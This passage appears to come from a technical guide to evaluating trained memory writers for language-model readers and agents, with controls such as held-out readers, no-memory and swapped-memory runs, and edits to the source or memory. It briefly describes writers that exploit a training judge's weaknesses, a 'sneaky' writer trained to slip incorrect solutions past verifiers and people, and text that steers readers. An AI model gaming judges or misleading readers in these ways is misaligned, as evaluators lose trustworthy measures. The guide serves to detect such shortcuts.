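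Xiong and colleagues link the smaller gains to the larger reader having less room to improve. It already scored 66.93% on the training dataset with the untrained writer's memories, compared with 56.50% for the smaller reader. This explanation is plausible, but specialisation would produce the same pattern. The figures are also imprecise, since 0.60 points is three questions out of 500. A second writer, with 27 billion parameters, produced gains of 1.29 and 0.80 points with the larger reader. All four gains are positive, which suggests that some of the benefit transfers, at least between two Qwen models.

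### New questions and new documents

A writer can adapt to its training questions as well as to its reader, so the designer should also hold out some kinds of question. Xiong and colleagues trained their writer on first-person questions, such as "Where did I put my passport?". They then had a model reword the test questions in the third person or without personal references, and asked the reworded questions about the same memories.

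| Wording of the questions | Gain from training, same dataset | Gain from training, different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Third person | 0.32 | 1.40 |
| No personal reference | 1.60 | 2.00 |

The questions were about the same facts, so the smaller gains suggest that the writer had partly learned to match the wording of its training questions. This would matter if another program searched the memories using different wording, but it matters less for a personal assistant, whose users will normally ask about themselves in the first person.

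The average gain also combines very different results across question types. On the training dataset, accuracy rose by 16.3 points for questions about conversations and 10.8 points for questions about the wearer's intentions. It rose by 2.3 points for one other type and fell for the remaining three. The largest fall, 4.9 points, was for questions about things the wearer had seen. Xiong and colleagues note that this type had far fewer training examples than the two that improved most. The percentages imply about 102 such test questions, so the drop is only five answers, but it is in the direction expected if the writer learned to favour the topics most common in training questions.

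Tang and colleagues trained their writer on scientific papers and also gave it a harder test on website privacy policies, where the reader had to extract different kinds of information. This time they compared it with the untrained writer, using the same reader as in training. The trained writer was ahead by 0.8 points on clusters and 1.6 on relations, compared with 13.5 and 11.0 on scientific papers, so only 6% and 15% of the training gain carried over.

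The paper describes this as successful transfer because the trained writer beat every other memory system tested on privacy policies, and its memories were about 30% shorter than the untrained writer's. Both points are true, but the untrained writer already achieved most of that high score. On five separate question-answering tasks, the trained writer improved on the untrained one mainly in one task and in some settings of another. Its training on scientific papers seems to help mostly with similar documents and tasks.

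### New memory frameworks

A designer can also hold out a memory framework. Fei and colleagues trained Tencent's writer in three frameworks and tested it in a fourth, EverMemOS, where it scored 56.89. In the same framework, Claude Opus 5 scored 54.04 and the writer's starting model scored 50.98.

The gain over the starting model was 5.9 points, against an average of 8.5 in the three training frameworks, so the transfer share is about 70%. The gain was also larger than the 1.5 points in MemOS, one of those three. The writer clearly learned more than the training frameworks' command formats.

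The gain was very uneven across the six measures that make up the score. Scores rose by 14.8 points on a travel benchmark and 17.3 on a coding benchmark, and these two gains account for about 90% of the net improvement. The trained writer did worse than its starting model on two measures, by 5.0 points on a test of long conversations and 1.5 on a shopping test. EverMemOS was the only unseen framework, so the transfer share could be quite different with another one.

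### New judges and human readers

A held-out judge can detect a writer that has learned to exploit its training judge's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues' gold model and the blind judge in the Poirot experiment both served this purpose. But a held-out judge can share those weaknesses, as Liu and colleagues found when one of their policies also did well with a judge it had never trained against.

People are useful held-out readers because they differ from language models more than language models differ from one another. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, studied whether training a model to write text that a weak model can check also makes the text easier for people to check. They found that rewarding models only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make the written solutions harder to follow.

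Training alternated between three models. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" writer learned to produce correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" writer learned to produce incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepted. As training continued, people working under a time limit judged the helpful writer's solutions more accurately, even though people played no part in the reward.

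This suggests testing a memory writer with a weaker reader, or even training it with one. A weaker reader would be more likely to misunderstand the abbreviations that a length cap might encourage. However, the mathematics experiment did not involve memories, and checking a solution differs from answering questions without the source.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky writer's solutions as training continued, even though those solutions were optimised to fool a small model. A human rater who sees only the memory may be just as easy to mislead, so raters checking for accuracy need access to the source.

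### Running without the memory

The no-memory score is the simplest control, and it works for agents as well as for readers that answer questions.

In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The agent saves short lessons from past attempts, each with a description of the situation it came from. When the agent later retrieves a lesson, it either turns the lesson into advice for the current situation or rejects it. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

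| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no memory | 76.4 | 66.1 |
| MemHarness, memory switched off for the test | 83.0 | 73.6 |
| MemHarness | 85.2 | 75.6 |

Scores improve by 8.8 and 9.5 points from the first row to the last, but the middle row shows that at least three quarters of this improvement remains when the agent has no memory to read. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore overstate the memory system's contribution. Wu and colleagues suggest that practice in adapting old lessons improved the agent's general reasoning. This is a real benefit of the training, but it is little evidence about whether the stored lessons are any good.

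The ALFWorld figure without memory is uncertain because the paper reports identical no-memory results, in all six task categories, for another test in unfamiliar rooms. One set may be a copying error. The full agent scored 85.9% in the unfamiliar rooms, so memory would contribute between 2 and 3 points during the test, whichever set is correct.

Removing the memory can also exaggerate its value if the reader was trained to depend on it. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep up to 32 recent steps in full and carry older experience in a summary of four vectors (lists of numbers). In one task, the agent watches 104 cards go by and must count the cards in each category. The agent with the summary answered 98.9% of questions correctly, and an agent trained without a lasting summary answered 68.0%. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly cleared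 its summary, the first agent did much worse than the second.

The first agent had never had to learn to manage without a summary, so the drop after clearing overstates the summary's advantage over a good strategy that doesn't use one. A frozen reader avoids most of this problem because it has not adapted to the writer. If the reader trains with the writer, the designer should also train a separate reader without memory as a second baseline.

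### Using another document's memory

An empty memory lacks the facts in a normal memory, and it also lacks headings, examples of the expected format and hints about typical answers. A memory that the same writer made from another document of the same type is a better control for these features.

Suppose the reader in the running example scores 0.40 with no memory, 0.70 with the right report's memory and 0.55 with a different report's memory. Half of the 0.30 gain then comes from something the two memories share, perhaps a mention of revenue, which is often what auditors object to. The other half depends on the particular report. A different report's memory can also push the score below 0.40 by giving the reader false information, and a drop like this is good evidence that the reader relies on the memory's content.

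Wang and colleagues ran this control by replacing an agent's summary with one from a different task. In the card task, the agent's answers then followed the counts in the other task's summary until the summary's next rewrite. In another task, the agent repeatedly searched a dark room for a key and a door. After the swap, it was much more likely to go first to where the key had been in the other room. These results show that the summary's content guided the agent's behaviour, which a fall in the score alone would not have shown.

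Wu and colleagues tried a narrower swap, keeping each retrieved lesson but replacing the description of where it came from with one from a random lesson. The agent's rejection rate for lessons rose from 8.7% to 13.3% in ALFWorld and from 56.0% to 63.3% in WebShop. When they removed the description, the rate hardly changed. They conclude that the agent compares a lesson's original situation with the current one.

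The increases support this, but they are small. In ALFWorld the agent still accepted nearly 87% of lessons whose descriptions were wrong. Many of those decisions may have been right, since the lessons themselves were unchanged and still relevant to the task. The agent completed 84.3% of tasks with the random descriptions, compared with its usual 85.2% and 80.0% with no descriptions. Having any description therefore seems to have mattered more in ALFWorld than having the right one.

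### Changing facts in the source

Changing a fact in the source and running the writer again can show whether the writer found its facts there or guessed them, which swapping memories cannot show. For example, if the auditors in the original report object to revenue booked on unsigned contracts, the altered version could have them object to the value placed on unsold stock. A writer that reads carefully will record the new reason, while one that relies on what auditors usually say will probably still mention revenue.

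The designer should count how often the answers follow the change. Suppose that after changes to ten reports, the reader gives the new fact in six cases, the old fact in three and something else in one. The writer or the reader must have supplied the three old answers from training or inferred them from passages that the designer forgot to change. An unusual replacement makes a better test than a common one, which the writer might guess.

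Wu and colleagues similarly altered the agent's current situation, using a strong language model to make small factual changes to 1,000 situations so that the retrieved lesson no longer applied. They then recorded what the agent did with the lesson.

| Environment and situation | Kept unchanged | Adapted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, original | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| ALFWorld, lesson no longer applies | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
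| WebShop, original | 0.0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| WebShop, lesson no longer applies | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

Wu and colleagues take the shifts as evidence that the agent responds to fine details, and the shifts are in the right direction in both environments. But in ALFWorld the agent still passed on more than a third of the lessons unchanged after they had stopped applying. The test recorded only the type of response, not its quality, so some of the adapted lessons may not have suited the new situation.

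### Editing the memory itself

Wang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could recover every card count from the agent's summary almost perfectly. They note that this shows only that the summary contains the information, not that the agent uses it. To test whether the agent used it, they kept the summary but blocked the agent from reading it. In the dark room, the agent's performance fell to the level of agents trained without a lasting summary.

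The designer can edit individual sentences in a text memory to test whether the reader uses them. A judge that finds the auditors' reason in the memory shows only that it is there. Suppose the designer changes the reason from unsigned contracts to unsold stock. If the reader's answer changes too, the reader is using that sentence. If the answer stays the same, the reader may already know the original reason or may have found it elsewhere in the memory, so the designer should look for a second mention before drawing a conclusion.

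Some edits to the memory should not affect the reader's answers. One is rewriting it in plain language, which keeps the facts but removes private abbreviations and unlabelled lists. If the score drops sharply and the rewrite lost no information, that suggests the writer and reader rely on a convention. Another is deleting a sentence that contains no facts from the source, such as the claim in the LinkedIn project that a relevance score was "extremely high". If the answers change, the sentence was influencing the reader without giving it any facts from the source.

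Edits can also separate the quality of a memory from the quality of the search that retrieves it. Xiong and colleagues gave the reader the entries that matched the annotated evidence, instead of having it search for them. For questions about conversations, training the writer then raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.5%, so the entries had improved. For questions about things the wearer had seen, accuracy was almost the same before and after training, at 38.2% and 37.3%. The larger drop on these questions in normal use therefore probably came from the search.

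### Matching checks to shortcuts

No single check covers every shortcut, so the designer needs to choose several.

| Shortcut | Check | Sign of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The reader answers from its own knowledge | No memory | The score hardly falls |
| The memory gives hints that suit any document | Another document's memory | The score stays well above the no-memory score |
| The writer guesses answers | Source with altered facts | The memory keeps the old or usual answer |
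| Writer and reader share a private convention | Held-out reader; memory rewritten in plain language | The gain shrinks |
| The text steers the reader | Steering sentence deleted | Answers change although no facts have |
| The writer keeps only what the questions ask for | New types of question about the same documents | The gain shrinks |
| The text appeals to one judge | Held-out judge; people who can see the source | Only the training judge's score rises |
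| The writer copies instead of selecting | Smaller length cap | The score falls roughly in line with the cap |
| The agent keeps its notes elsewhere | Saved files removed | The agent fails despite having its summary |

All of these checks can miss an error that every part of the test shares. Suppose the report states that the auditors "could not rule out" a false entry, and language models tend to misread this to mean that the accounts were clean. If a language model also wrote the answer key, the writer will record the wrong conclusion, every reader will repeat it, and it will match the key. Removing the memory will still lower the score, and editing it will still change the answers, as they would with an accurate one. Someone has to compare the memory with the report to find the mistake.

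Adding readers helps less when they resemble one another. If the five held-out readers in Tang and colleagues' experiment had been drawn independently from all possible readers, a 95% confidence interval for the transfer share on clusters would run from about 30% to 90%. The uncertainty is probably greater, because two of the five are closely related to the training reader and all five are language models.

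A designer can check how often two readers make the same mistakes, as Lee and colleagues did with two safety classifiers. Here, the designer would give both readers the full source. If their mistakes mostly coincide, a person or a model from a different developer may be a better second reader, even if weaker overall.
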